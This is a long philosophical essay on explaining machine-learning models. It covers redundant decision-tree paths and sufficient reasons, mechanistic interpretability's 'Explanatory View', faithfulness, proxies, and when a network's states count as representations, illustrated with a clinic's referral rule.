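To guarantee a referral, a set of her values has to include at least one from each row. Mathematicians call such a set a hitting set, and every hitting set from which nothing can be removed is a sufficient reason. Here the set must include stiff neck and drowsy because of the last two rows, and those two values also cover the first two rows.

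For a larger tree, a program can start with all the results on the path and try dropping each one in turn. If the remaining results allow a path to a different answer, the program puts the dropped one back. The time this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the tree. In the 2020 experiments, one of the learning programs took 70 seconds on average to build a tree, and removing the redundant results took another 0.06 seconds.

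Some related questions are much harder. According to *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (2025), it is NP-complete to decide whether any sufficient reason for a tree's answer contains every feature in a given group, if the group can be any size. No known method does this efficiently in every case. Counting the sufficient reasons that contain a particular feature is harder still. If a bank publishes its tree, a program can efficiently check whether two features, such as age and postcode, ever appear together in a sufficient reason for refusing a particular loan applicant. Checking whether a long list of features ever appears together may be impractical.

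The definition also covers combinations of values that nobody could have. If patients were never drowsy without a stiff neck, drowsiness alone would determine the answer for every real patient, but the definition would still require both signs. Izza and colleagues' 2022 method lets users exclude impossible combinations, but somebody has to know which ones are impossible, because the tree does not contain that information.

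Sufficient reasons depend only on the function a model computes. The clinic's small network computes the same function as its trees, so its answers have the same sufficient reasons. The advantage of a tree is that finding a sufficient reason is quick. *No silver bullet* (2023), a direct reply to the case for readable models, accepts this advantage but concludes that readers usually can't improve on the redundant path by eye, so even readable models need software to explain them.

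### Whether small trees avoid the problem

A defender of readable trees can answer that nobody should use a tree with 2,046 tests. Rudin recommends sparse models, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. She blames older learning methods, which add tests one by one, for producing models with 200 conditions where five would do. Her remedy is to search for the model f that minimises

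(share of training cases that f gets wrong) + λ × (size of f),

where λ is the loss of accuracy that the designer would accept to make the model one unit smaller. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce errors by at least one percentage point. Keeping trees shallow does limit the excess. In a tree with at most six tests on a path, no path can have more than five redundant results.

But redundancy is common in small trees too. In 2020, Izza and colleagues used two programs to learn trees from 80 public datasets, and reported results for 30 of them. One program was limited to six levels of tests, and on average 32% of the paths in its trees were redundant. The other had no such limit, and its average was 47%. The 2022 paper examined published trees from methods that search for the best sparse tree, and between 55% and 75% of their paths were redundant. One of these trees, for tic-tac-toe,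 came from a method that Rudin helped to develop. It has a path with five test results, two of which are enough to determine the answer.

These findings are less damaging if the only worry is length. Izza and colleagues treat a model as interpretable to the extent that its explanations are short, though they acknowledge that interpretability has no agreed definition. Rudin thinks the definition varies from field to field. Few people would struggle to read a path of five test results, but they cannot tell from the path which two of the five matter. A doctor who attends to the other three may miss symptoms crucial to the diagnosis.

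McTavish and colleagues offer a better defence of readable models by rewriting the tree. Their method collects all the paths that lead to a positive answer, joins them with "or", and uses a standard procedure from logic to remove everything superfluous. It then does the same for the negative answers. For either of the clinic's trees, the method gives "refer if (fever and rash) or (stiff neck and drowsiness)", which is the rule the clinic started with. All equivalent trees take the same form after rewriting, and no explanation taken from that form contains anything redundant. The rewriting can be slow for large trees but is manageable for small ones. The shortest version may omit some sufficient reasons, so they also describe a longer version that lists them all.

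This preserves most of what Rudin wanted, because the rewritten model is readable and gives the same answers as the tree, but it gives up the claim that the path is the explanation. Rewriting a tree as rules also doesn't guarantee that the rules contain nothing superfluous. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) describes redundant rules and redundant conditions in rule sets, and gives formal tests for finding and removing them. *Relevance-Aware Rule* (2026) divides methods for deleting conditions from a tree's paths into those that preserve every answer and those that allow some answers to change. The second kind can delete more conditions, but the shortened rules may then give different answers from the tree, which was Rudin's complaint about imitations.

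### Whether the path still reports what the machine did

The girl's path is redundant but true, because the model did test for fever and rash before it got to the signs that settled the answer. A sufficient reason can be false as a report of how the model reached its answer. For a patient with all four signs, stiff neck and drowsiness are a sufficient reason, but the original tree reaches its answer after testing for fever and rash and never tests for stiff neck or drowsiness.

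In Marr's scheme, a path belongs to the algorithmic level and a sufficient reason to the computational level. An engineer looking for a faulty thermometer, or a manager who wants to know why nurses spend so much time checking for rashes, needs the path. The girl's parents want to know what about their daughter led to the referral. On Woodward's account, the answer should mention things that would have changed the outcome if they had been different. Removing the stiff neck or the drowsiness from her record would cancel the referral, while changing the fever, the rash or both would not.

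As a compromise, Izza and colleagues propose looking for sufficient reasons only among the results on the path. For the girl, this gives stiff neck and drowsiness, which the model tested and which fix the answer, so they would be natural to give her parents as the explanation. For the patient with all four signs, however, it gives only fever and rash. If the rash turned out to be felt-tip pen, the parents would expect the model to withdraw the referral, but it would not, because stiff neck and drowsiness are also sufficient. People who want to challenge a decision need to know every sufficient reason, including any that involve signs the model never tested.

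Whether the path reports what the machine did also depends on how the machine runs the tree. A programmer could store the clinic's rule in the rewritten form, or have a chip test all four signs at once, and still show patients a drawing of the original tree. The drawing would still give the right answer for every patient, but it would no longer describe the steps the machine took.

### Forests and boosted trees

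Many of the most accurate tree models combine a large number of trees. In a random forest, the trees vote and the majority determines the answer. In a boosted model, each tree contributes a number, and the sign of the total determines the answer. Each tree may be readable, but the model runs a patient's data through all of them. In a forest of 500 trees with six tests on each path, one prediction involves 3,000 results. These results are the actual computation, and a patient could check each one, but they would explain very little.

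Sufficient reasons still exist for these models, because the definition depends only on the function the model computes, but they are much harder to find. Most methods translate the forest into a logical formula and use a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (Takemura, Otani and Inoue, 2026) instead uses answer set programming, a kind of logic programming that makes it easier to list many explanations or add a user's preferences. In tests on 20 datasets, the method worked well for listing explanations based on a majority of the trees, but it worked poorly on large forests.

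*Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) uses more computation to convert the whole forest into a logical circuit. A program can then efficiently list every sufficient reason for a decision and every shortest way to reverse it. That would solve the problem of the felt-tip rash, at least for forests small enough to convert.

*Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) notes that sufficient reasons for boosted trees guarantee only the predicted class, and extends the approach to the model's confidence, which people may also care about. Suppose a boosted model refers every patient whose total is above zero, and the girl's total is 4. Her sufficient reason guarantees that the total stays above zero, but another patient with the same two signs might have a total of only 0.1. Her parents would know why the model referred her but not why it was so confident.

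### Why the rule is right

For a five-year-old patient, the condition "less than 8 years old" in MYCIN's tetracycline rule is a sufficient reason for the answer. It determines the answer whatever the other features are, and nothing in it is superfluous. Clancey had exactly this information and still didn't understand the rule. Removing redundant conditions from a path makes it clearer what the model's answer depends on, but it doesn't explain the rule's connection to growing teeth.

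The readable models Rudin defends are meant to show how a model works, not how the world works. From her list of three rules, a defendant aged 19 can see that his age and sex led to the prediction, but not why men of his age are arrested more often. They may commit more crimes, or the police may watch them more closely, and the three rules are consistent with either explanation.

Sheh and Monteath suggest that a tree could explain a little more if its developers kept information from training. The clinic could record, for instance, how many patients with a stiff neck and drowsiness its doctors had referred. That record would help explain why the model has the rule, and it might give the parents more confidence in the rule, but it wouldn't explain why those patients were in danger.

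Readable rules do help people look for that account. Rudin describes a neural network that had picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine, not anything about the patient's body. A doctor who found "portable" on a path in a decision tree would see at once that something was wrong, because doctors know that the choice of X-ray machine does not cause disease. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped her team much more than the choice of algorithm, because it led them to errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had come about. The team had to use what they knew about the grid, including its records of cables from the 1890s, to recognise those errors.

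## The view that trained networks contain implicit explanations

A large neural network has no readable decision path, and nobody wrote down its rules. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that trained networks still contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour, which researchers can extract and understand. They call this the Explanatory View. They want to justify mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside networks.

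Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast their view with one on which a model only extends past cases to new ones, much like Deutsch's oracle. If such a model recommends a share, an investor's only reason to trust it is that its earlier recommendations made money. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want the investor to have reasons that concern the business itself. They think the reasons for a model's predictions lie in its internal mechanisms, so people have to study those mechanisms to find them.

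### From regularities to an implicit explanation

Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. The world contains regularities, and data drawn from the world inherit them.
2. A network that does well on new cases has picked up some of those regularities.
3. The network's internal structure captures them more concisely than a list of cases would.
4. The network works out each answer from internal states that stand for features of the case.
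5. These computations and their intermediate results therefore amount to an explanation of how the network reached its answer, whether or not anyone has understood it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "structure" to mean compressibility. Someone who wants to record the movement of an ideal pendulum can write down thousands of positions, or just an equation and the starting conditions. Random noise has no such shorter description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect compression with understanding because a good explanation also exploits regularities. But a zip file is no easier to understand than the original document, so they count a compression as an explanation only if it helps people understand something.

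A larger version of the clinic's rule shows how a network could compress data. Ten pairs of signs give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, kinds of patient. A network with one middle unit for each pair needs only 221 weights and thresholds. Suppose training on 10,000 records produced this network. The records would cover less than 1% of the kinds of patient, so if the network got the rest right, it could not have stored their answers.

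Training can produce intermediate steps that developers did not specify. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite work by Olah and colleagues on a network trained only to classify images. The network had learned to detect windows, wheels and car bodies, and it used these to recognise cars.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the idealised version of such an account an ur-explanation, from the German prefix for something original. It explains a network's behaviour on some range of inputs in terms of its learned internal structure. For the clinic's small network, the ur-explanation would be that one unit detects fever with rash, another detects stiff neck with drowsiness, and the output unit refers the patient if either is on. Ayonrinde and Jaburi claim that a network has only one ur-explanation. It is a separate question whether that is true, and another whether people could always understand the ur-explanation.

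### The same answers by different steps

Suppose the clinic trains another network, this one with four units in its middle layer. Each unit switches on if the patient has at least one of two signs: fever or stiff neck, fever or drowsiness, rash or stiff neck, and rash or drowsiness. The output unit refers the patient only if all four units are on.

This network gives the same sixteen answers as the original one. A patient with a complete pair, such as fever and rash, switches on all four units, because each unit responds to one sign from each pair. A patient with no complete pair lacks at least one sign from each, and the unit for those two missing signs stays off. But the values in the middle layer are different:

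| Patient | Original network | Four-unit network | Answer from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, stiff neck, drowsy | 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | refer |
| Fever, stiff neck | 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | do not refer |

The explanation "the network checks for each complete pair and refers the patient if it finds one" always predicts the right answer for both networks, so it is behaviourally faithful to both. Only the original network follows those steps, so the explanation is explanatorily faithful only to that one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation is explanatorily faithful over some range of inputs to the extent that the intermediate values sᵢ it gives for each layer i closely match the model's actual values xᵢ.

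Some researchers require only a behavioural explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs. The explanation about complete pairs would pass this test for the four-unit network, since an observer could use it to predict every answer. That may be enough for the girl's parents, but it would lead an engineer trying to repair the network to look for a fever-and-rash unit that does not exist.

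Requiring an explanation to match a network layer by layer can also be too strict. A network could check for fever with rash in one layer and for stiff neck with drowsiness in the next, carrying the earlier result forward. It would follow the same steps as the clinic's original network, but in different layers. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026), which Ayonrinde co-wrote, makes this point about layers and proposes a different standard. An explanation has to describe each component well enough for someone to reconstruct what it does, within a chosen tolerance. "This component computes a mathematical function" is true of every component, but nobody could reconstruct one from it. Someone who can reconstruct all the components can combine them to recover the network's answers, at least if the tolerance is tight enough to stop small errors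 from adding up.

### A full trace of the computation

The simplest way to match a network's steps is to write all of them down. For the girl with a fever, a stiff neck and drowsiness, the original network does this:

1. It adds 1 for fever and 0 for rash. The total, 1, does not exceed 1.5, so the fever-and-rash unit gives 0.
2. It adds 1 for stiff neck and 1 for drowsiness. The total, 2, exceeds 1.5, so the other unit gives 1.
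3. It adds 0 and 1. The total, 1, exceeds 0.5, so the network refers her.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such a record, or trace, the "straightforward explanation". The trace is a formal proof that f(x) = y, where f is the network's function, x the input and y the output. They count it as an explanation because it gives the whole computation that led to the output. It is also a deductively valid argument of the kind Hempel wanted, if the network's weights and thresholds can count as the laws his account requires.

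They consider a trace a poor explanation because it is usually neither concise nor illuminating. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion paper, measures conciseness by the number of bits needed to write an explanation down. They also value fruitfulness, the probability that an explanation gives to data that were not available when someone came up with it. A trace of a network with a billion weights could involve a billion multiplications, so it would score badly on conciseness. It would also score badly on fruitfulness, because a trace for one patient doesn't predict the answer for the next. The ur-explanation in terms of pairs fits in a sentence and covers all sixteen kinds of patient.

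The Explanatory View is interesting only if trained networks contain something shorter and more general than their traces. A network with random weights also has a trace for every input, as does a pocket calculator, so if a trace were enough, the view would be true of them too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think trained networks do contain something more, mainly because these networks succeed on new cases.

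### The no-miracles argument

In the philosophy of science, Hilary Putnam argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were far from the truth. Engineers use relativity to make satellite navigation work, for example, which is a reason to think relativity is approximately true. The argument also supports the existence of things that nobody can see, such as electrons. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the same reasoning to networks:

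1. Trained networks make accurate predictions about new cases.
2. If their representations and computations did not correspond, even roughly, to things and laws in the world, this success would be a miracle.
3. An ordinary explanation of the success is better than a miracle.
4. So the networks' representations correspond to things in the world, and their computations approximate the structure of the task.

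The philosopher Bas van Fraassen replied to Putnam that the success of current theories is unsurprising because scientists have discarded the unsuccessful ones. Training likewise discards settings that produce errors. This explains why a network does well on its training records, but not why it does well on patients outside those records, so the objection does not refute premise 2. The objection would be stronger if developers had tried so many networks that one did well on new patients by luck.

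The argument also requires an estimate of how common the right structure is. Suppose one candidate network in a thousand has roughly the right structure and always succeeds, while one in a hundred of the others succeeds anyway. Out of a thousand candidates, about eleven will succeed, and only one of them will have the right structure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that an earlier formal version of the no-miracles argument ignored such base rates, and refer readers to a Bayesian version by Dawid and Hartmann that avoids the mistake. Applying the Bayesian version to networks would still require estimating how often a network with the wrong structure succeeds.

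They then use the same argument to support a researcher's explanation of a network. Suppose the researcher's explanation, E, accurately predicts the network's internal values at each layer, and these values behave like representations when researchers intervene on them. It would be a remarkable coincidence if E did so well without resembling the network's ur-explanation, U, so E is probably close to U.

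This second use seems stronger than the first because researchers can record and change any value inside a network, while the clinic's doctors cannot look up the true structure of an illness.

 

Evidence supports E only if E could have failed the test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this general point about checks on explanations, citing work by Adebayo and colleagues on methods whose output stays the same after someone randomises a network's weights. Such output cannot reflect anything the network has learned. Similarly, if a researcher adjusted a flexible formula until it matched a network's recorded values, the match would not be a coincidence, but it would not be evidence either.

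A better test is to predict an intervention's result before running it. If the explanation about pairs is right, holding the stiff-neck-and-drowsiness unit at 0 should cancel the girl's referral but not the referral of a child with fever and rash. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that the statistical tests researchers use may be much too weak to show that an explanation matches a network's steps.

### Memorised cases and shallow rules

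A network can give correct answers without having captured the rule behind them. The clinic refers only seven kinds of patient, so a network with seven middle units could use one for each kind and look patients up. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that some networks have memorised answers or rely on "bags of faulty heuristics". Memorising alone does little to weaken their argument, which starts from success on new cases. A network that had memorised 10,000 of the million kinds of patient would have no basis for deciding about the others.

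Shallow rules are more troublesome, because they do work on many new cases. Suppose a network refers anyone with at least three signs, ignoring which signs go together. Any three signs include a complete pair, so every referral is correct. The network misses only patients whose sole signs are fever and rash, or stiff neck and drowsiness, so it gets fourteen of the sixteen kinds of patient right. If the patients it misses were rare, it would make few mistakes on new records. A large network might combine hundreds of shortcuts like this, each reliable for some patients.

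Ayonrinde and Jaburi can reply that a collection of shortcuts is internal structure too. The network failed to refer a child with only fever and rash because it counts signs, and that is a true explanation. They also claim only that some networks have learned genuine algorithms, and cite networks that do modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of remainders.

This reply preserves the claim that networks have ur-explanations, but it weakens the claim about compression, because an accurate account of hundreds of shortcuts and their exceptions could be nearly as long as a list of cases. Researchers have to find out whether a particular network contains anything more compact, since good results on new data do not show that it does.

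### Accurate predictions from proxies

Proxies cause a different problem for premise 2. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) discusses networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images but relied partly on the markers that show which side of the body is which. Swapping these markers between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images came from different sources, so differences between the sources helped predict the diagnosis. When the researchers tested the networks on images from new hospitals, performance fell by about half.

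Testing in new hospitals exposes a proxy only if the proxy fails there. Oh and Jin suggest that patients' positioning may be a proxy that does not. If disease and position go together in every patient researchers can find, a network that detects the disease and one that detects how patients are lying will make identical predictions. Researchers could tell the networks apart using a sick patient in a healthy patient's position, but they would have to create that case by editing an image, or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. To do either, they would already need to know something about the disease or the positioning.

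Oh and Jin argue that even perfect accuracy would not be enough to show that a network works as the illness does. The clinic's original network and its four-unit network agree about every patient but take different steps, so they cannot both work as the illness does. Accuracy measures how well a network's outputs match what happens in the world, and faithfulness measures how well an explanation matches the network. Neither takes into account the steps by which things happen in the world.

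The best reply is to distinguish explaining the network from explaining the world. "The network responds to the side marker" is a true and useful explanation of the network's answer, even though it explains nothing about COVID-19. Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and think ur-explanations become more likely to capture the world's true structure as networks predict better. They hope, for instance, that biologists will learn about proteins from networks trained on protein data. Oh and Jin leave room for a more modest hope, that a mechanism found in a network could suggest a hypothesis for scientists to test by other means. Developers could also build causal assumptions into a network, but that causal structure would then come from the developers.

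### Structures that people could explain

The phrase "implicit explanation" may also overstate what a network contains. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write both that networks contain explanations and that the networks' internal structures "admit" explanations. The second claim could mean only that someone could explain those structures. Someone can explain a pendulum's motion, which is regular and compressible, but few people would say that the pendulum contains the explanation.

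Being able to misrepresent something is not enough to make a network's internal state an explanation. Defenders of the view can reply that a network's internal states stand for things, affect its answers and can be wrong. If a fault switched on the fever-and-rash unit for a healthy child, the unit would misrepresent the child, while nothing in a pendulum can misrepresent anything. This is a real difference if the unit does represent the signs, but a faulty thermometer can also misrepresent the temperature, and it does not explain the weather. The clinic's network can be wrong about a child, but unlike the textbook page on tetracycline, it contains no claim about reasons that could be false.

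Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that nobody could define explanatory faithfulness without ur-explanations. Yet their definition compares an explanation with a network's internal values, which exist whether or not they amount to an explanation. Physiologists can be right or wrong about how the heart works without supposing that the heart contains an explanation of itself. It is safer to say that a trained network has a definite mechanism, which researchers can describe correctly or incorrectly. Mechanistic interpretability could still discover that mechanism.

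Balmer's formula shows that a compact structure can come close to an explanation without being one. The formula correctly predicted hydrogen lines beyond the four he started with, but it didn't explain why they follow that pattern. Bohr later explained this with his model of the atom.

Even the claim about mechanisms may be too optimistic for large networks. Stein (2026) argues in *Does Mechanistic Interpretability Research Provide Mechanistic Explanations?* that a mechanistic explanation requires researchers to divide a network into parts, find out what each part does and show how the parts together produce the network's behaviour. He thinks the evidence suggests that the organisation of networks is too complex to divide this way, and that central examples in the field do not provide mechanistic explanations. If he is right, these networks still have traces, but researchers may not find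 a shorter account based on separate parts.

Gauderis and colleagues propose rewriting a tangled network as simpler parts that compute the same function. This could reveal a division that is hard to see in the original layers. But if researchers check only that the final answers match, the rewritten network may take different steps from the original, as the rewritten version of the clinic's tree did.

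### Whether the view covers decision trees

Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the Explanatory View as a view of neural networks. They class decision trees as interpretable by design, though they say large ones can be hard to read. Their argument would apply equally to a tree that an algorithm had learned from patient records. If the tree does well on new patients, it has picked up regularities and compressed them, and the results of its tests are intermediate steps. If the view is sound, learned trees also contain ur-explanations, and people can easily read the ones in small trees. Gauderis and colleagues also include decision trees in their framework, as models whose explicit structure people can interpret directly and completely.

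For a tree, explanatory faithfulness favours the path over the sufficient reason, redundant tests included, because only the path matches the tree's steps.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define ur-explanations in terms of learned structure, which makes trees written by hand an awkward case. The clinic's tree would have an ur-explanation if an algorithm had learned it from the records, but not if the staff had written it. It would be strange for two identical trees to differ in this way, so the definition should probably cover any structure that produces a model's answers, whether or not it was learned.

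Learning a tree from data would not have solved Clancey's problem either. From thousands of prescriptions, an algorithm could have learned a tree that captured the rule that doctors do not give tetracycline to children under 8. The tree could have predicted new prescriptions accurately in many hospitals because the doctors were following that rule, but it would have contained nothing about tetracycline's effect on teeth.

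## Whether carrying out a rule amounts to representing it

A tree that has learned from prescriptions to withhold tetracycline from young children carries out the doctors' rule. People who think that such models contain explanations can agree about this with people who think that they don't. The disagreement is over what else is true of the tree, and it helps to separate four claims that someone could make about a system and a rule:

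1. The system's behaviour fits the rule. A clinic that tossed a coin for every patient could, with luck, spend a whole morning doing exactly what the rule prescribes.
2. A mechanism in the system implements the rule, so the system would also give the prescribed answer for patients who have not come in yet.
3. A state of the system represents the rule. It stands for the rule, the system uses it that way, and it could be mistaken.
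4. A state of the system represents why the rule holds.

None of the later claims follows from the earlier ones. A thermostat set to 70 degrees reliably turns on the heating when the room is colder, so the first two claims are true of it. One of its states may also represent the temperature, but none represents why anyone would want a warm room. Clinicians could be anywhere on the scale. One might refer drowsy patients with stiff necks out of habit, another might remember the rule and be able to question it, and another might know that an infection around the brain can cause both signs and can kill. The clinic's tree and network are harder to place. Philosophers have argued about a similar case, a chess program, since the 1970s.

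### A chess program and its queen

In a 1977 review of Jerry Fodor's *The Language of Thought*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett recalled a programmer's criticism of a rival chess program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark helped predict the program's play, since opponents could usually count on chasing its queen around the board. But nothing in the program resembled the sentence "I should get my queen out early". The habit emerged from rules about other things. Dennett took this to show that people can usefully describe a system as thinking something that isn't written anywhere in it.

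Fodor held that a thought has to be explicit to have effects. On his theory, thinking is a causal process that operates on sentence-like symbols in the head, and a belief can help cause an action only if a symbol with that content takes part in the process. He also argued that anyone who can think that the nurse called the doctor can think that the doctor called the nurse, as we would expect if people build both thoughts from the same parts.

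In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor answered Dennett's example by limiting his claim. The contents of thoughts must be explicit, but the rules that take a thinker from one thought to the next need not be. Lewis Carroll had shown in 1895 why some rules have to work this way. His tortoise accepts P and "if P then Q", but refuses to conclude Q without a further premise, that Q follows from the first two. When Achilles writes that down, the tortoise demands another premise, that Q follows from all three, and so on forever. A system that had to consult a written rule before every step would likewise never take a step. On Fodor's account, "get the queen out early" describes how the program moves from one state to the next, rather than one of its thoughts.

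Clinicians also carry out rules of inference that they don't represent, so doing the same doesn't count against a network. The question is whether the network represents this particular rule about patients, or the reason for it.

### Information without representation

In *Inexplicit Information*, Robert Cummins (1986) agrees with Dennett that such descriptions are common and useful, but asks what in the system makes them true. He describes several ways a system can have information without representing it, and the clinic's models have examples of each.

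Some of a program's information lies in the order of its steps. Cummins imagines a program that diagnoses faulty circuits and checks the capacitors only after it has verified that the power supply works. When it reaches the capacitors, the power supply must be working, although nothing in the program's memory records this. Similarly, when the clinic's original tree reaches the test for drowsiness, the patient must have a stiff neck and lack either fever or rash.

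Other information lies partly in the surroundings. Directions to Cummins's house could list only turns to take and houses to count. A visitor could follow them there, but nobody could work out from the directions alone where Cummins lives, because the information is as much in the streets as in the directions. The clinic's rule also depends on its surroundings. It picks out patients in danger only because of the diseases that cause these signs in the people who come to the clinic.

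Information can also lie in the instructions that a system executes. Suppose the chess program did contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". Cummins thinks even this program would not believe it should deploy its queen early. It would execute the instruction much as a rubber band executes "if pulled, stretch". It does represent the positions of the pieces, because it records them and uses the record to choose moves. He thinks a representation counts as knowledge or belief only if it is available as a premise in reasoning and open to evidence, and the queen instruction is neither.

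Cummins argues that a program's file represents the instruction to the software that runs the program, not to the chess player that results from running it. So the fact that anyone can read the instruction in the file doesn't show that the chess player represents it. Similarly, the clinic's tree represents the rule to a nurse who reads it on a poster in the corridor, but when the tree runs as a program, it works only on the patient's signs and carries out the rule without representing it. This doesn't undermine Rudin's case for readable models, which concerns what a reader can learn from a tree.

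Cummins gives another example to distinguish a rule from the reason for it. An experienced repairer follows the rule "if the appliance doesn't start, find out if it is plugged in". A novice starts from the belief "if the appliance isn't plugged in, it won't start" and works out that the plug is worth checking. The novice is slower and makes different mistakes. Cummins thinks the rule and the belief are different pieces of knowledge, though many researchers treated them as the same knowledge in different formats. Someone could also use the belief to work out how to keep a dangerous appliance off, whereas the rule only covers what to do when an appliance won't start.

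### Testing whether a network represents a stiff neck

A network's weights correspond to Cummins's instructions, but the activity of its units could still represent something. Machine-learning researchers often call any internal state a "representation", which makes the question trivial. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) uses a stricter sense from the philosophy of cognitive science. Its criteria are that a pattern of activity carries information about a property, that the system uses that information to perform its task, and that the pattern could misrepresent the property. Harding offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

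Suppose the clinic trains a larger network on doctors' written notes. Nobody ticks a box for "stiff neck" any more, so the network has to infer it from phrases such as "cannot bring chin to chest". Researchers suspect that a group of units in a middle layer does this.

To test for information, they train a probe, a separate classifier that reads the activity of those units and predicts whether the patient has a stiff neck. If Z is whether the patient has one and h is the activity, the information that h carries about Z is

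I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h).

H(Z) is the uncertainty about whether a patient has a stiff neck, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the units' activity, h, is known. If half the patients have stiff necks, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe's expected error, measured as cross-entropy, cannot be lower than H(Z | h), so an expected error of 0.2 bits would mean that the units carry at least 0.8 bits of information about stiff necks.

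But the network might not use that information. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With the right apparatus, someone might decode the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't show that the pond represents the word.

To test whether the network uses information about the patient's neck, the researchers change the activity so that it carries less of that information, and check whether the network's answers get worse. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read these units, so Harding requires the change to make every plausible probe for stiff necks less certain. The change must also leave the predictions of probes for other properties almost unchanged. Otherwise, it might also erase information about drowsiness, and the worse answers would not show that the network uses the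 neck information. If a girl's only signs are a stiff neck and drowsiness, the change should make the network less likely to refer her.

The possibility of misrepresentation matters because mere information can't be wrong. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) observes that a rock and a thermometer both convey information, but only the thermometer seems to have the function of representing the temperature. Suppose a doctor writes that a child is drowsy and that her father has a stiff neck, and the network wrongly refers the child. Researchers can shift the units' activity towards "no stiff neck" and change nothing else. If the network then answers correctly, the units had misrepresented the child's neck, which explains the mistake. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who adopt Harding's criteria, describe the opposite test, in which researchers copy the relevant activity from a patient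 with a stiff neck into the network's run for a patient without one and check whether the network now makes a mistake about that patient.

Whether a state is mistaken also depends on what it is for. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of a brain area that responds to objects that look like faces, which misrepresents them only if we assume its task is to detect faces. Similarly, if the clinic's units respond to a teenager who slept in an awkward position, the response is correct if their task is to detect stiff necks but mistaken if it is to detect signs of infection. To handle this, Harding defines representation relative to a task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes claims about representation less general and so less useful for explaining behaviour. It also drops the misrepresentation criterion, which *Standards for Belief Representations in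 LLMs* (2024) finds redundant for its own purposes. Both papers still use some version of the other two criteria.

### From features to reasons

If the units pass these tests, the network represents stiff necks, whereas the pond does not represent the word. Networks can also represent relations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same three criteria to a small network in which an internal state could stand for two faces having the same expression. But neither "this patient has a stiff neck" nor "this patient has a stiff neck and is drowsy" explains why she needs a hospital. The clinic's network connects those signs to referral through weights, which it applies without representing them.

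A represented explanation would need a state that stands for a connection in the world, for instance that an infection around the brain causes both signs and puts the patient in danger. Harding's test for information does not work for this as it stands, because the connection is the same for every patient. There is no uncertainty about it, so H(Z) is 0, and I(Z; h) is therefore 0 for any network. A probe could be right every time by always answering "yes", without reading any units.

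Researchers would have to vary the fact, or at least the information the system receives about it. They could build a system that reads a page of pharmacology before it advises on each prescription. Half the pages would describe tetracycline as staining children's teeth, and half would describe it as damaging their livers. The researchers could then use a probe to detect which description the system had read, and check whether the system uses that information.

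### Chalmers's proposal

David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, also thinks that features are not enough. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Chalmers wants researchers to interpret AI systems by finding their propositional attitudes, which is what philosophers call beliefs, desires and similar states. To do this, researchers need to identify whole propositions, which can be true or false, and the system's attitude to each one. A system that believes banks often refuse loans to some group is very different from one that has this as its goal.

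He uses a broad notion of attitude that does not require a mind, so a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal that it be 70. This credits the thermostat with more than Cummins would credit to a rubber band, but both of the thermostat's states are about the temperature, not about why anyone wants it to be 70.

The aim is a "thought log", a running list of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, it might list the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Chalmers also describes "reason logging", which would link two attitudes whenever the earlier one played a substantial role in forming the later one. A log for the clinic's network could link "she has a stiff neck" and "she is drowsy" to "refer her". To explain why those signs call for a hospital, the log would also need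 an entry about infection, linked to the referral.

Whether the log of Dennett's program should include "get the queen out early" depends on what gives a state its content. A theory that assigns attitudes by interpreting behaviour might include it, while Fodor's would leave it out. Chalmers acknowledges that nobody has a complete theory of content, and notes that most existing theories rely on information, use or both, as Harding's first two criteria do.

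Existing methods can find some propositions. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello and found that probes could read the state of the board from its activity, such as a black tile on square e4. When researchers changed the activity to match a white tile there, the network's moves suited the altered board. Meng and colleagues edited a language model, GPT-J, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But the input "Rome has a tower called" did not produce "the Eiffel Tower", so the edit had not changed everything that should follow from it. Chalmers concludes that this editing method does not seem to reveal a robust representation of the proposition.

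Chalmers thinks an account of a system's algorithm would not explain why the system acted and would miss generalisations, though he accepts that it often predicts behaviour better than an account of the system's attitudes. This is a good argument for looking for attitudes even if the algorithm alone is enough to predict everything a system does, but it doesn't show that any particular network has an attitude about the reason for its rule.

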